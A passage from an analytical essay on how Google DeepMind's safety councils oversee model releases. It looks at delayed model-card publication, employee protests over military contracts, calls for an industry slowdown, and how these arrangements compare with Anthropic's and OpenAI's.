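Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was fully available. The first explanation contradicts the spokesperson's statement, at least for the assurance evaluations. The second fits what Google said about the final version, and would let the company postpone publishing results for as long as it labeled the model a "preview", even though many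 people were already using it.

Either way, Google did not treat publication as a condition of release. This is fairly good evidence that the launch date mattered more to the company than prompt disclosure, but much weaker evidence about the RSC. The council could have read every test result in March and reasonably recommended the launch, since a late document doesn't make a model more dangerous by itself. It is also unclear whether the council was responsible for publishing the card. If its members asked for the card to come out with the model, they did not succeed, but there is no public evidence that they asked.

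The episode does show why a company's assurance that it finished its tests is a poor substitute for evidence. A one-page statement from the RSC giving its meeting date and recommendation would have answered much of the criticism without revealing anything sensitive.

### The protests over military work

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. According to TIME, which reported the letter that August, the signatories also wanted a new governance body to keep military customers from using the laboratory's technology in future. Ibrahim responded at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME saw, she said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud customers had to follow its terms of service.

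The RSC, which Ibrahim co-chaired, already existed, and its task was to review projects and collaborations against principles that then ruled out weapons. The signatories may have asked for another body because they thought the RSC was too weak. More probably, they asked because it had no authority over the contracts that worried them, since it reviews the laboratory's work and Google Cloud signs its own deals. This would seriously limit the council's role, because a model can pass every laboratory review and then go to a customer whose plans the reviewers never considered.

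Google does not appear to have created the body. In February 2025 it removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, and Nolan attributes a later union drive to that decision. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May some London staff formally began trying to unionise. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, where it says it is negotiating in good faith.

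Alex Turner, who had worked on the laboratory's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the Pentagon deal. He said he had argued against it inside the company for months and tried to win the support of Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Nolan's account of the dispute mentions neither council. Turner may have approached one without mentioning it, or may have known that the contract was outside their remit. Still, it is a little discouraging that a safety researcher with a serious ethical objection looked for an influential ally instead of a formal process.

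The dispute is direct evidence that Google will go ahead with a valuable contract when hundreds of its employees object. It doesn't establish that Google overruled a council, because nobody has reported that either council gave an opinion. It is also weak evidence of how the company would treat a warning about a model's dangerous abilities, because Turner and the other protesters were arguing about who should use Gemini and for what. An executive could reject their view of the military and still take a failed safety test seriously.

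A union might protect dissenters better than another committee would. If a manager punished a council member for objecting, the council could probably do nothing, but a union could support a complaint. Senior executives would be unlikely to belong to the union, however, so it would mainly protect the researchers and testers who supply the councils with evidence.

### Hassabis and the call to slow down

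In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same month, Google DeepMind launched an institute for debate about AGI. Its first essays discussed independent testing and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026).

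Hassabis's support for a coordinated slowdown could help the councils a little. A reviewer who wants to delay a model can now point out that the laboratory's chairman thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. But by September Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory from day to day, and a coordinated slowdown differs from a delay by one company because no laboratory loses customers to the others if they all wait. Someone can support a coordinated slowdown and still want Google to release its next model on time, and Google made two Gemini 4 models generally available in October and November.

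His position is also evidence of how strong the pressure is. If a laboratory could easily slow down alone whenever its reviewers were worried, its leaders would have less need to ask rivals to slow down too.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

Google's main American rivals also leave most safety decisions to insiders, but they have published more about who makes them. The evaluator METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details differ, and the table compares the arrangements the companies described in 2025.

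| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who accepts the risk of a dangerous model** | An unnamed governance function | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| **Main internal reviewers** | The RSC and the ASC | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group |
| **Formal outside influence** | Alphabet's independent directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors | The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors |
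| **Can that outside body stop a release?** | Not specified | Only through the directors it elects | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. They also elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed that proportion to grow to a majority. This arrangement helps keep the trustees' appointment independent of the company, while it is unknown how members of Google's councils are appointed. But the trustees don't review individual models for approval. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, from May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both had to approve the relevant decisions, and they had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

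The officer is as much an insider as Legg. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the post in October 2024. However, the policy let staff report a breach to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to bring complaints about the officer to the board. Google has published nothing so specific about either of its councils.

Critics have questioned how well these protections work. In a 2024 LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the exact terms. Anthropic has also loosened its own rules. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed to meet its security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. In February 2026,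 according to TIME, it dropped a central promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. In both cases the company changed what the officer and the Trust had to enforce, and as far as outsiders know, nobody overruled them. Google made the same kind of change when it removed the approval of response plans from its framework.

Under the same revision, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and has said it will seek external review of them under certain conditions, as the Frontier Risk article notes. Google has no equivalent. Such review lets outsiders disagree with the company in public, though it doesn't let them stop a model.

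OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the closest equivalent to the RSC. Its members are internal, and they assess the evidence and recommend what to do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, makes clear that the company's leadership can reject their advice. That power is a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement, but disclosing it is an advantage over Google's, where readers can't tell whether the RSC's advice is binding. The group has some authority of its own, since it "reviews and approves" the descriptions of possible harm that OpenAI uses to set its thresholds.

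OpenAI's reviewers face the same competition. Kahn and Nolan reported that the 2025 revision allowed the company to consider releasing a very risky model if a rival had already released a similar one. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Clear public cases of OpenAI's leaders overruling the Safety Advisory Group are hard to find.

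OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above that group and passes more of the seven tests than any known body at Google DeepMind. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, Altman was a member, and critics objected that he would be overseeing himself. He left that September. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Alphabet's independent directors could presumably delay a Gemini release too, but nobody has given them that specific task.

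Formal power can still fail when the company's staff and investors oppose its use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, half of whose members were outsiders, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who removed him lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about the safety of a particular model, but any committee considering blocking a popular launch will remember it.

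The Safety and Security Committee is not known to have refused a release either. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore know as little about its decisions as about the RSC's, but they do know who chairs it, that he doesn't work for Altman, and that he has the authority to refuse a release.
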